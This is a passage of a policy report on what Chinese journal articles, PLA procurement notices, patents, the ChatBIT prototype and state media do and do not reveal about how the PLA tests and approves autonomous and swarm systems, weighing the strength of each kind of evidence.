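This paper is better evidence than a survey of American practice because it shows authors in a PLA unit working on an operational test. However, the abstract doesn't give the tank's model, any figures or the test's verdict, and it doesn't mention autonomy. The advantages it lists are mostly about convenience. To know whether the PLA could rely on the method, an outsider would need to see how often digital and live tests of the same tank led to the same verdict.

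Liang and colleagues disclose much more, because their test subjects were imaginary. One of their proposals is a measure of how well a swarm's communications would survive an attack. They give each drone *i* an influence score, *S<sub>i</sub>*, which is its share of the swarm's total influence. The score depends on how many direct links the drone has and how much the network's efficiency would fall without it, with weights chosen by experts. They then calculate

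*D* = −Σ *S<sub>i</sub>* ln *S<sub>i</sub>*

The result is highest when every drone has equal influence. For 100 drones the maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61. A lower value means a few drones matter much more than the rest, so an enemy who finds and destroys them can do more damage.

The authors tested the measure on two computer-generated networks of 100 randomly placed drones, which scored 4.4094 and 4.4863. In simulated random and deliberate attacks, the network with the higher score stayed better connected, as the measure predicted. Two networks are a small sample even for testing the formula, and the exercise involved no aircraft, radios or jamming.

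The same authors propose a formula for scoring search algorithms but report no trial of it. They also recommend four steps for evaluating a swarm's algorithms: choose the measures, assemble real and simulated data, run simulations under extreme conditions, and hold an operational test to find out where the algorithms work and where they fail. They report no results from the operational test, the step that would count most toward approval.

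Other papers fall between these two. *A digital design method for system test based on mission engineering* applies its method to an unnamed joint inspection task. *On the Construction of Marine Unmanned Test and Training System* sets out a framework for testing and training with unmanned systems at sea, including a mock enemy force, and offers it as a reference for people who organize such work. Neither abstract reports how any unmanned system performed.

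### Does a call for standards mean that none exist?

Chinese authors' calls for test standards do not establish that the PLA has none, although that is the most common inference from this literature. Liang and colleagues seem to support the inference strongly when they describe Chinese work on test standards for swarms as nearly blank, but their claim concerns research on general standards for features peculiar to swarms, such as cooperation without central control. In the same article, they credit China with early facilities for checking single measures and performance figures. They also cite a 2018 Chinese standard for assessing deep learning algorithms, which NUDT helped write, and recommend it as a useful reference for judging whether a swarm's algorithms are reliable. The standard belongs to an industry group, not the military, but it gave testers something to start from.

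Engineers may ask for work on standards because they have too few or because they have too many. In *Exploration and Application of Armaments Test Standard Information Management Mode*, Shi, Yu and colleagues at a ship design institute in Shanghai write that performance test standards are growing more complex, and that troops, builders and designers all need somebody to sort them out. This doesn't refute Liang and colleagues, since ships have a much longer testing history than swarms, but it does show why "the PLA lacks test standards" is too broad a claim to be useful.

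Publication delays add to the difficulty. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, write that research on testing swarms suffers from unclear measures, vague standards and backward methods. The journal published the article in January 2024 but received the manuscript in March 2022, only weeks after the new regulations took effect. A reader who went only by the publication date could easily conclude that the regulations had not helped.

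Complaints like these may arise because the authors don't know what the PLA has. The article by Zhao and colleagues had a master's student as its lead author, and military test standards may be closed to most university researchers. Other authors may have access but be unable to mention what they have seen.

Liang and colleagues may also want funding. They had a grant from the National Natural Science Foundation, and they end by promising further research on the gaps they identified. Researchers everywhere have reason to describe their own subject as important and neglected. That is a reason for caution about the word "blank," but it doesn't make the complaint false. Self-interest could explain the complaint about evaluation methods and software platforms, since the team offers its own. It explains the complaint about standards less well, since the team doesn't offer a finished set.

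The gap may instead be real. Authors with different employers describe similar problems, and the EDD's published configuration standard contains no rule for changes from retraining a model. For swarms and learning systems in 2020 and 2021, a real gap seems the most likely explanation, since the technology was new and standards usually take years to write. The case for a gap in 2026 is weaker because most of the complaints are several years old.

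A dated military standard for testing swarms or learning systems would best settle the question. Liang and colleagues were wrong or uninformed if the PLA had issued one before December 2020, but they may have been right at the time if it was issued later. Even the standard's title and number would help, and these might appear in a catalogue, a contract or the references of a later article.

Researchers could also draw a better sample by searching for the PLA's own terms, such as 试验鉴定 (test and appraisal) and 作战试验 (operational test), together with the words for unmanned, autonomous and swarm. For each article, they would record who employed the authors, when the journal received the manuscript, and whether the authors reported a test or only proposed one. If authors at test ranges cited standards by number while university researchers still called for them, lack of access would be the better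 explanation. If range staff called for the same standards, the gap would probably be real.

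## What procurement notices reveal about testing

Unlike journal articles, which show what Chinese engineers think the PLA should test, procurement notices show which testing tools some PLA units have tried to buy, including simulators, verification software and evaluation datasets. But most public notices are for small projects, and a unit that buys a testing tool may never require anyone to pass a test with it.

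### Who posts notices, and why

PLA units, laboratories and military universities post notices when they want outside organizations to bid for work. State-owned defense companies also post them, though less often. The two largest public studies of these documents come from CSET, the Georgetown research center. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou 2025) covers notices that announce the winners of contracts, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul 2026) covers the earlier requests for bids.

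The PLA can buy in secret, and its most likely reason for advertising is to attract bids from firms that have never worked with it, because China's defense conglomerates have struggled to develop AI and commercial firms have not. Probasco and colleagues think this also explains why many requests are so specific, even on subjects as sensitive as cyberattacks and tracking satellites. Firms have an incentive to bid on small public contracts because, as McFaul and colleagues note, doing well on one can give them access to work that the PLA offers only by invitation or to a single supplier. The later stages of a successful project may therefore be less visible than the first.

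Probasco and colleagues use "RFP" for four kinds of document: procurement announcements, disclosures of an intention to buy, requests for price quotations and open tenders. One project could produce more than one of these, and the researchers report no step for merging them, so 9,000 documents may represent fewer than 9,000 projects.

A typical request gives the task, the technical requirements and the terms of delivery. In November 2024, for example, NUDT, the PLA's defense technology university, advertised for one self-driving vehicle to counter small drones. While driving itself, the vehicle had to detect a drone by radar within 4 kilometers and lock on to it optically within 3. It also had to carry a microwave device, supplied by the university, that could counter the drone from at least 1.5 kilometers away. NUDT would disqualify any bid that could not meet a starred requirement, such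 as the use of a particular army truck chassis or emergency stops both on the vehicle and by remote control. The vehicle was for research and teaching.

The figures in this notice could serve as pass marks when the vehicle arrives, but they cover a narrow case. NUDT named the DJI Phantom 4, a consumer drone, as the typical target, and a vehicle that can find one at 4 kilometers might do much worse against a swarm.

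Some notices cite military standards. In April 2024 NUDT, a PLA university, required the supplier of an information platform to follow GJB/Z 102A-2012, a military guide to software safety, when planning for faults and recovery. Another buyer could require the same for drone software. Buyers can also leave standards out of the public notice. In a July 2025 notice for upgrades to its graduate admissions system and other software, NUDT said it would give the detailed coding standards only to the winning bidder, once that bidder had signed a confidentiality agreement. If a public notice about drones names no test standard, that is therefore weak evidence that the buyer has none.

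Award notices are shorter. They identify the product or service and the winner, and about three-quarters give the price. Most also name up to three of the bidders. The notices rarely describe how the buyer will check the work.

### The 9,000 requests

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related RFPs that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the RFPs using keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, which they used to check whether each document met their definition of AI-related. Their broad definition excludes medical systems but includes anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could run or support them, or the collection, processing or labeling of data.

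The model also translated each document into English and extracted the main details. The researchers checked some of the translations by hand. They then read a large subset of the requests, consulting the original Chinese for those they analyzed. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. They did not count requests by technique or military task, because many documents were too vague and others covered several techniques or tasks. The study can therefore show that the PLA asked for a certain kind of system, but not how many requests concerned testing.

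Most of the projects had fairly small budgets, and many had to be finished within three to six months of signing, which fits the researchers' view that the PLA is experimenting. They found no request for a major weapon system.

These findings show that most of the requests come well before the PLA would certify anything. In six months a company might write control software and show that it works, but the PLA could hardly also take the product through status appraisal, a trial production run and an operational test in that time. The short deadlines are therefore not evidence that the PLA rushes its official tests, since most of these projects would not have reached that stage.

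A few requests are closely related to autonomous weapons. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software that supports deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The software also had to let humans or other programs give it feedback while it ran. Others were for communications within swarms of different kinds of unmanned machines.

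The study largely left out robotics and autonomous vehicles, which the researchers promised to cover later. They kept a robot or drone only if the request tied it to a task such as reconnaissance or relaying messages. CSET does not appear to have published the promised study by early December 2026, although the researchers' magazine essay mentions some requests for drone swarms and robot dogs. A shorter article on computer chips and language models, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, followed in April 2026. In it, McFaul and Bresnick describe a request for a system to command an "unmanned cluster" with the help of a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They again promise further research, this time on language models and computing power.

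The largest public study of PLA requests thus provides the least information about the machines most relevant to this report. Readers can't easily fill the gap, because the study doesn't cite individual requests and the requests are no longer online.

### The award notices

An award notice is better evidence than a request because it shows the buyer found a supplier. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years and identified 1,560 winning organizations among 3,789 bidders. They used similar methods, except that a person decided whenever the keywords and the language model disagreed about a notice.

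The 2,090 notices that gave a price covered contracts worth $535.5 million in total, an average of about $256,000 each. China's military spending runs to several hundred billion dollars a year, so the public AI contracts are a tiny part of it. State-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for companies that reported no state ownership. But among the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts, companies that reported no state ownership won more contracts than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

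The data are incomplete for the first four months of 2023, so the researchers compared May to December in each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20 percent, although they report it as 16 percent.

There were more than 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards over the same period, but these totals don't show what share of requests led to contracts. The researchers did not match requests to awards, some award notices are missing, and the PLA may fill a public request without announcing the winner.

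*Harnessed Lightning*, an earlier CSET study (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts, all from 2020. It was long the main source for claims about what the PLA buys, but it covers purchases made before the current test regulations and before the PLA could buy large language models. The later study's sample is much larger, at 2,857 contracts, but the increase does not measure growth in the PLA's demand for AI because the two studies covered different periods and defined their samples differently.

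Award notices also miss much of what the PLA uses. Sichuan Tengden, a company that reports no state ownership, sold the PLA's missile force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden also won six of the contracts in the dataset, but McFaul and colleagues' account of the TB-001 in service relies on sources other than award notices. The PLA usually buys major weapons from state-owned companies without open competition, so someone looking only at public awards could miss the most important drones.

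### Simulators, test sites and evaluation software

McFaul and colleagues include test and evaluation technologies among the goods in their dataset, though they don't count them separately. Several of the contract titles they quote sound relevant:

- A subsidiary of the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation won a contract to develop measures and a model for verifying how well a sensor package works on the Rainbow-4 drone.
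- Beijing Jiaotong University won one for a module to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, with a "verification environment".
- Tsinghua University won one for software that generates virtual targets for drones, which the researchers think could help to stress-test targeting systems.
- Northwestern Polytechnical University won almost $700,000 for the design and verification of an unnamed model algorithm.

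The Rainbow-4 title is the most interesting because it names a particular drone and concerns the measures for judging it. CSET translates 效能 in the title as "performance", in the phrase "performance verification", but the word usually means "effectiveness". In the glossary of the CMC Equipment Development Department, the operational test covers combat effectiveness, while the performance test uses a different word, 性能. The contract may therefore have covered how useful the sensors would be on a mission, not just whether they met their specifications. The title doesn't show whether the work was part of an official test.

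Simulator contracts are more ambiguous. Feihong, the maker of the FH-97A, won a contract for a simulation system covering several types of small drone, and a research institute of the China Electronics Technology Group won another for simulating drone control. Either product could help engineers find faults or teach soldiers to fly drones. A third contract, worth $222,111, went to the satellite and software company PIESAT for a virtual simulation system that was clearly for training, according to the contract's title.

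Some requests also include datasets for testing. According to Probasco and colleagues, a PLA buyer of software for detecting deepfakes, which are fabricated images and recordings of people, wanted four detection models and three benchmark datasets. The buyer evidently planned to measure how well the software worked. A similar request for drones might specify a set of images on which a targeting model must reach a certain score.

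Test sites are the hardest of these purchases to find. Xi'an Jiaotong University, a civilian institution, advertised for 60 days' use of an urban test site for up to 1.4 million yuan (roughly $200,000). The site had to extend at least 5 kilometers and include streets and at least three usable buildings. The operator needed a secrecy clearance for weapons research and production. The university said only that the site was for a particular test task. Such a site would suit trials of drones or ground robots, but also of radios or sensors.

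The title of that notice, "use of a test site and comprehensive support services", contains no word for AI, drones or software, so a search for AI-related titles would miss it. The method McFaul and colleagues used could make this problem worse, because their list of words that mark a title as unrelated to AI includes the Chinese for "target range", "equipment" and "construction". A notice to build a range for drones could match all three. The language model might still have flagged such a notice, and a person would then have made the final decision, but the word list makes notices for test facilities more likely to be excluded. Probasco and colleagues adapted the method for their requests, so neither dataset is a sound basis for saying that the PLA seldom buys test facilities for autonomous systems.

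A purchase notice can show that a testing tool was available to the buyer, but it does not by itself show whether the results count toward certification. Suppose a PLA laboratory buys the virtual-target software and runs a drone's targeting model against it. The laboratory might be looking for faults before an official test, comparing two designs, or collecting material for a journal article. If nobody had made the test compulsory, the drone could fail every run and still enter service. For the test to count toward certification, somebody must have the authority to require it, there must be a pass mark, and failure must have a consequence, such as a delay in approval. These matters belong in the test master plan or a binding standard.

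### What acceptance covers

Procurement contracts lead most clearly to acceptance testing. The military standard for this testing, GJB 3677B-2023, applies to the inspection of equipment that the PLA has ordered or sent for repair. It covers complete systems, their main components, separately ordered spare parts, imported equipment and modified equipment. Buyers may use the standard as a reference for other purchases, so a university that buys one experimental vehicle may have more freedom to decide how to check it.

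Under the CMC Equipment Development Department standard, military representatives first decide whether an item is ready for inspection. The manufacturer must have a working quality system, current approved drawings, and permission for any changes or departures from the specification. It must also have done its own inspection and passed the product.

The representatives then inspect every item or a sample. They carry out most non-destructive checks alone. For destructive, lengthy or expensive checks, they work with the manufacturer, and they can send an item to a qualified outside laboratory if the manufacturer lacks the facilities or if it is a civilian product that the military has adopted. In every case, the representatives reach their own conclusion. They return a failed batch to the manufacturer, who must find the cause and correct it. If the batch fails again, they reject it and suspend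 further acceptance. Serious faults in equipment that troops already have can also lead to a suspension.

Two exceptions matter when dating a weapon's approval from its appearance with a unit. First, inspection can start before the military has signed the agreement for supervising the contract, although the certificate can't be issued until the agreement is signed. Second, with permission, representatives can carry out some checks during a unit's training. In that case, the equipment leaves the factory with an interim quality document and receives its certificate after passing the remaining checks. Soldiers could therefore be using a drone before its acceptance is complete.

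### A swarm-control contract from request to fielding

A hypothetical example illustrates the limits of the public record. A PLA unit wants software that lets one operator direct 80 small drones as they search for vehicles. It posts a request for proposals with a five-month deadline. To pass, the swarm must complete 20 flights over a field where the unit has parked ten trucks, and find at least nine of them on each flight.

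The unit would first have to choose its measures, which is difficult for swarms. Zhao and colleagues, the university team that complained of vague standards, had to sort the measures in earlier studies into basic and composite ones before they could recommend ways to use them. Buyers can now also draw on two standards that the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, issued on the same day in September 2025. One covers verification testing of unmanned systems that perceive, decide and act together, and its companion covers evaluating their effectiveness. Neither is a GJB. If the unit cited them in its RFP, that would show that one buyer found them useful, but a citation in a GJB or a test master plan would be much better evidence that the military requires them.

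A swarm that fails one flight in ten would still have about a 12 percent chance of passing all 20 flights (0.9 to the power of 20). A pass would also apply only to parked trucks in that field, with nobody jamming the signals. The buyer might reasonably be satisfied, having received the prototype it paid for, but the prototype is still far from official approval, as the table shows.

| Step | What happens | Likely public trace |
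|---|---|---|
| Request | The unit describes the task, the main requirements and the deadline | An RFP, unless the unit buys in secret |
| Award | The unit chooses a supplier | An award notice, often with a price |
| Detailed specification | The supplier signs a confidentiality agreement and receives the remaining standards | None |
| Delivery of the prototype | The unit checks the software over 20 flights | Usually none |
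| Formal program | The PLA approves a development project, sets requirements and adopts a test master plan | Usually none |
| Performance test and status appraisal | Testers measure performance, and reviewers settle the design | Perhaps a notice for a simulator or test site, or an article about "certain equipment" |
| Trial production and operational test | Troops or testers use the swarm against an opponent | Perhaps an article or a state media report, without the full results |
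| Approval for fielding | Reviewers decide whether the swarm may enter service | Usually none |
| Production and acceptance | Military representatives inspect each delivery | Perhaps an award notice, but no inspection records |
| Fielding and in-service assessment | Units receive the swarm, and evaluators study how well it serves them | Photographs, training reports, or notices for parts and repairs |

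Public traces of a procurement are most likely at its beginning and end. An outsider might find the request for proposals and the award from one year, and a photograph of soldiers with a similar swarm from two years later. Those traces would be the same whether the swarm passed every official test in between, the unit kept the prototypes and started training with them, or the unit bought a different swarm from another company.

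The production order might not lead to a notice even if everyone followed the rules. The CMC Equipment Development Department's glossary defines "integrated procurement" as one contract covering several stages of a weapon's life, from early research to maintenance. It also defines purchases from a single supplier, which the buyer settles by negotiation. If the swarm's developer held either kind of contract, the PLA would not need to advertise when it moved from a prototype to mass production, so the lack of a second notice would not show that the project had failed.

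### What a paid-for request proves

Military buyers have a reason to describe their needs accurately, and they have to pay for what they order, unlike an engineer who calls for better tests in a journal. When PLA bodies pay universities to analyze the uncertainty of learning systems, or to build software that tests drones with false targets, it is fair to conclude that some people who control budgets want to know where such systems fail.

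The argument is weaker for requests than for awards because requests can go unfilled. WireScreen, a firm that studied Chinese military purchases of American chips, found failed tenders and supplier shortages in the procurement records. Reuters reported on a November 2024 PLA tender for AI-powered robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but could not establish whether anyone had fulfilled it. State media have shown armed robot dogs in Chinese drills, which makes the tender look plausible, but the images don't show that the PLA received the cooperating robots it requested.

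A contract's value is also weak evidence of a tool's official authority. The contracts average $256,000, an amount a laboratory can afford to spend exploring an idea that no weapons program will ever adopt. Knowing the buyer would help show whether a tool had an official use, but for most of the contracts they discuss, McFaul and colleagues name the winner and describe the buyer only as the PLA. If an official test institution bought the "verification environment", it probably wanted it for testing equipment, while a university department might have wanted it for a doctoral project.

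The notices show that the PLA is looking for control software for groups of drones, for simulators and for ways to check learning systems, and that it has found suppliers for some of them. They can't show how well the products work, and Probasco and colleagues say they have no information on how the systems performed in tests or operations, or on whether the PLA adopted them. The notices also don't show whether any autonomous weapon had to pass a particular test, what score it needed or who could overrule a failure.

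That gap would narrow if an official test institution bought evaluation software for a named drone and its notice cited the GJB or test master plan that required it. Such a notice would connect the tool to an actual approval. The PLA has good reason not to publish these details, but some references to military standards do appear in public notices, as in the NUDT notice that cites a software safety guide.

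Orders for batteries, spare parts and repairs may be more useful for judging what is in service. A unit that repeatedly buys batteries for one type of drone is probably flying it, and such routine purchases have little propaganda value. The CSET award dataset is a poor source of these orders because its researchers treated a title combining "drone" with "battery" or "spare parts" as evidence that a notice was unrelated to AI. A direct search for the orders could show which drones units use regularly, but not whether those drones had passed their operational tests.

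## What patents and prototype papers reveal

A Chinese patent application proves that someone filed a description of an invention on a particular date. It names the inventors and usually their employer, so it is a good record of who was working on what. It is much weaker evidence that the invention works, and weaker still that soldiers use it. A prototype paper is stronger evidence because it normally describes something that has been built, but the prototype may never leave the laboratory.

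### From application to product

An engineer who thinks of a way for a drone to plan its own route around enemy radar can apply for a patent as soon as she can explain the method on paper. A granted patent lets her stop others from using the method without permission. The examiner works from documents and checks that the invention is new, inventive and practical. "Practical" means only that somebody could make or use the invention with good results, so the engineer doesn't need to have built the drone.

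A patent can't show whether the inventor ever built the aircraft it describes, or whether a prototype crashed or flew well but lost out to a competitor's. An outsider would need a test report or footage to establish that a prototype worked, and signs of regular use by a unit to establish that the PLA had fielded it. China's patent office normally publishes an application about 18 months after filing, unless the applicant asks for earlier publication, so a search in December 2026 will miss many applications filed since mid-2025.

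Chinese engineers have reasons to patent inventions that nobody will use. Liang, the air force professor who led the review of swarm testing, mentions more than 20 national and defense patents in his author biography, alongside his 70-odd papers. That figure includes applications as well as granted patents. The patent office also runs a national competition, and its 2025 notice, sent to the EDD among others, offered up to 790 awards for inventions and simpler "utility models". These incentives make a count of patents a poor measure of military progress, though they don't show what share of military patents are worthless.

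### Secret defense patents

China keeps many sensitive inventions out of the public record. The *Patent Law of the People's Republic of China (2020 Amendment)*, which China's patent office, CNIPA, published in 2020, leaves inventions that affect national security and need secrecy to separate state rules. The CMC and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued the main regulation for defense inventions in 2004. WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, hosts an English translation.

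Under this regulation, a special office examines applications for defense patents, which applicants deliver by hand or by confidential post. When an application succeeds, the public patent bulletin gives only the filing date, grant date and patent number. A second bulletin carries the abstracts and claims, but it is a state secret. Anyone who wants to read a full description needs permission and a good reason, such as defense research.

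Top-secret inventions don't get even a number, because Article 4 bars them from defense patents. This is clear in the Chinese text, but the English translation is garbled and seems to bar every invention related to defense. The defense patent office also regularly sends someone to look through ordinary applications, and it can turn one into a secret application if the patent office consents. The *Implementing Regulations of the Patent Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) provided a similar secret track for inventions that affect national security outside defense.

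China's public patents are the ones that officials did not think worth hiding, or failed to notice. A researcher who finds dozens of public patents on how drone swarms navigate, and none on how they choose targets, can't conclude that nobody in China is working on targeting. Patents on targeting may exist but be secret, or the work may be too secret to patent.

China later declassifies some of its secret patents. In 2018 the defense patent office released more than 4,000 for civilian use, according to Defense Mirror's *China Offers 4038 Military Patents for Civilian Use* (2018). But declassified patents are probably a biased sample too, since officials would be more likely to release inventions that no longer mattered militarily.

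The government should know which defense patents someone intended to use. The 2004 regulation, in WIPO's translation, gives the relevant ministry or military department four months to write an opinion on using each new patent. If a department then assigns an organization to use the invention, the defense patent office registers the decision and reports it in the secret bulletin. That register would contain much of what outsiders try to guess from public patents.

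The EDD and the agency that oversees the defense industry drafted a revision of the regulation and opened it to public comment around the start of 2024, the law firm Kangxin Partners reported. In their notes on the draft, the two bodies acknowledge that information about defense patents circulates poorly and that the patents are difficult to turn into usable equipment. Because the EDD also oversees weapons testing, this is unusually authoritative evidence of a gap between patents and practice.

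The draft would also change the incentives. The state now pays the owner of every new defense patent, and if an employee made the invention at work, the employer must give the employee at least half. This rewards getting a patent, whether or not anyone uses the invention. The draft would limit these payments to inventions made without state research money and tie more of the inventors' rewards to use. It would also tell departments to manage the quality of applications, require organizations with defense contracts to file fully and promptly, and have officials review old secrets regularly. The revision does not appear to have taken effect, since WIPO's legal database still listed the 2004 text as the latest version in July 2026.

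### Two investigations that used patents

Patents are more useful when analysts read them alongside other records. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American security company Recorded Future, examines how the PLA might use generative AI for intelligence work. It draws on patents, military newspapers, academic papers, procurement records and contractors' advertising.

The patent that Haver covers in most detail came from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state-owned arms maker Norinco. Its inventors proposed to further train a military language model, based on the open Chinese model ChatGLM, on five kinds of intelligence, including spies' reports and intercepted signals. They wrote that the model could then support every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. The academy applied in October 2024 and received the patent in May 2025.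 (Haver's summary of key findings puts the application in December, but the body of the study and its footnote say October.) The grant doesn't show that the academy ever obtained the spies' reports. The patent's publication does show that screeners don't hide everything that sounds sensitive, so a public patent may still be important.

Haver found five more applications from PLA institutions, all filed between June and December 2024, for tasks such as summarizing public information and processing satellite images. Haver considers the patents a sign that the PLA is probably serious about testing and using the technology. That seems fair, but the AI models listed in these documents may not be ones the inventors used. One application, from a systems engineering institute at the Academy of Military Science, refers to Google DeepMind's Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow. DeepMind never released any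 of the three to the public, so the inventors almost certainly hadn't used them. Applicants often name every model that might fit their method, to protect as much as possible. A description of a specific step is better evidence that inventors used a model. Inventors at the academy's War Research Institute, for example, described using an OpenAI interface to fine-tune their model.

In the procurement records, Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI, but only three cases in which the PLA or the defense industry had probably bought the technology for intelligence work, or tried to. Another 15 were plausible but too vague to confirm. Haver concluded that the PLA had designed such tools and had probably bought some, but that it was unclear how widely the PLA would use them or how well they would work. Haver didn't judge whether the technical claims were true, and warned that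 developers and sellers have a motive to exaggerate.

In October 2025, Reuters published a broader review of hundreds of papers, patents and tenders on military AI. About two dozen of the patents and tenders concerned drones that could recognize and track targets, or fly in formation with little human help. In one patent application, Beihang University, known for military aviation research, used a DeepSeek model to help a drone swarm decide how to deal with small drones and light aircraft. Reuters concluded that Beijing was making a systematic effort to use AI for military advantage. It also said that it could not establish whether all the products existed, and that patents don't necessarily indicate working technology.

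Reuters used patents most convincingly to study what researchers had in their laboratories. It counted 35 applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips from academics at NUDT and seven other universities with a history of defense research. Only 15 from the same institutions mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. When an inventor writes that a model was trained on an A100, as one at the PLA's Rocket Force university did, the inventor probably ran that experiment. But Reuters could not tell whether the chips had arrived before the United States restricted their export in 2022.

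Performance claims are harder to use. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University described a system that assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the times are right, they measure only the system's speed, and its assessments could still be wrong.

### The case of ChatBIT

In 2024 six researchers, some from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science and others from civilian universities, published a paper on a chatbot called ChatBIT. They had built it from Llama, a language model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. The story spread after Reuters published Pomfret and Pang's article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* on November 1 that year. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published a longer account the same day, Sunny Cheung's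 *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*.

The researchers started with a version of Llama that has 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and help analyze public information. Accounts differ on whether they used the first Llama or Llama 2. Pomfret and Pang say Llama 2, but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first version.

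The researchers then compared ChatBIT with other models, including Vicuna-13B, another chatbot based on Llama. According to Sunny Cheung, ChatBIT did better on BLEU and ROUGE, two scores that measure how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference text. It also described the US Army Research Laboratory correctly, while Vicuna's description was wrong. But BLEU and ROUGE are poor tests of factual accuracy, because an answer with one wrong date could match the reference almost word for word and still mislead a commander.

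Both accounts also report that the rival, Vicuna, had about 90 percent of GPT-4's ability, which makes ChatBIT sound close to the best model of its day. Vicuna's developers had claimed only 90 percent of the quality of the ordinary ChatGPT of early 2023, based on a rough test with GPT-4 as the judge.

The coverage sounded stronger than the paper.

| Question | Headlines and commentary | What the researchers reported |
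|---|---|---|
| What is it for? | "Military use" (the headline on Pomfret and Pang's article) | Answering military questions and analyzing intelligence, with planning, training and command to be explored later |
| How good is it? | "Powerful" (Sunny Cheung) | Better than models such as Vicuna-13B on text-matching scores and sample questions |
| Is it ready? | Its makers think it ready for deployment (Sunny Cheung) | Current language models make serious factual errors and are unsuitable for direct use on public intelligence (Haver) |
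| Does the PLA use it? | The PLA's adaptations are improving national defense (Sunny Cheung) | They did not say |

The two readings in the third row may be compatible, because the researchers could have meant that ordinary models were unsuitable and that ChatBIT fixed the problem. But a few sample questions would be weak evidence that it did. Pomfret and Pang's article is more careful than its headline. They refer only to "potential military applications" in the first sentence, and they note that the paper didn't specify whether the model was in service.

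They also quote Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, who called 100,000 records a drop in the ocean next to the trillions of words and word fragments that most models learn from. But Llama had already learned from a huge body of text, and fine-tuning needs far less. Vicuna's developers used only about 70,000 conversations. A better reason for doubt is that nobody outside the team has published a test of ChatBIT.

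In the two years since, no public evidence appears to have emerged that a PLA unit uses ChatBIT. The closest follow-up is a December 2024 patent application that Haver describes. In it, Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's makers, and his colleagues proposed a specialized model that would write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. They mentioned Llama as one of several possible starting points. The application shows that the work continued, but not that any analyst received the briefs. ChatBIT may simply have become outdated, since the PLA was seeking DeepSeek's models in tenders by early 2025.

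Other prototype papers in Sunny Cheung's article are closer to autonomous weapons. Engineers at the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China used Llama 2 to help train a program that jams enemy radar in air combat. The program's reward score, which measures how well it does by its designers' own rules, rose by about 25 to 31 percent. The engineers had run a simulation, although the heading above this part of the article describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for electronic warfare. To learn whether the jammer worked, they would have had to test it against a real radar whose operators were trying to defeat the jamming.

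### Patents on testing unmanned systems

A few inventors have tried to patent the tests themselves. *Unmanned system autonomy grade evaluation subject generation method based on complexity analysis* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to set the tasks for grading a machine's autonomy. The method divides environments and missions into levels of complexity, then combines test scenes with test questions so that each combination corresponds to a grade. For example, a ground robot might earn a low grade for following an empty road in daylight and a high one for finding a hidden vehicle in a ruined town.

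The inventors probably work for the PLA. Three of their five names also appear on *Evaluation of Information Usefulness in Human-Computer Interaction Based on Information Template Libraries* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which gives its authors' address as the Academy of Military Science's Institute of Systems Engineering. That paper also deals with grading unmanned systems, so people at an important military institute seem to have been working on autonomy grades in 2024 and 2025. The patent abstract doesn't specify what grade a combat drone would need or mention any requirement to grade one.

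An earlier patent has a more obvious military owner. In PLA Unit 32801's *Method and device for generating test case of unmanned system* (2021), the inventors describe software for building simulated tests. The user picks a map, a route, fixed and moving objects and traffic rules, and a server turns them into a test case. The inventors compare their method with civilian simulators such as Apollo, a platform for self-driving cars. The traffic rules suggest that they had vehicles on roads in mind, and the abstract doesn't mention jamming or an opponent, which an operational test should include. (An English entry in Patsnap, a commercial patent database, mixes in text about knitting machinery, so researchers should check the original.)

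A patent's claims define what other people may not do without the owner's permission. They can't show what the PLA requires, because they don't oblige any tester to use the method. Unit 32801 could own its patent for 20 years and test every vehicle some other way. Even a voluntary standard, such as CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), is closer to a rule because it sets out a test procedure for others to follow. An inventor's name among the drafters of a GJB on autonomy would be a useful lead, since a GJB could make the method compulsory.

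Inventors' complaints about existing tests also deserve less weight than they may seem to. Hu and colleagues write that methods for setting autonomy tests were lacking. Two years earlier, Beijing Aerospace Measurement & Control Tech's *Test method for autonomous unmanned system* (2022) stated that there was no unified way to test AI systems. Engineers and academics have made similar complaints in journals, but patent applicants have an extra motive to make them, because an invention must be new and the easiest way to make it look new is to describe a gap that it fills.

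## What state media and parades reveal

Chinese state media have shown more of the PLA's autonomous hardware than patents or procurement notices have, sometimes in motion. But the military or the Communist Party approves what they show, and their reports usually explain what a machine is supposed to do without saying how often it failed.

### Who approves the coverage

PLA Daily (解放军报) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, notes that nothing appears in it without institutional authorization. Its readers are mostly serving members of the PLA and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The public has also had access to it since 1987, according to the translator's notes to *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article from the paper. The high command therefore uses PLA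 Daily to address its own officers, knowing that civilians and foreigners can read it too.

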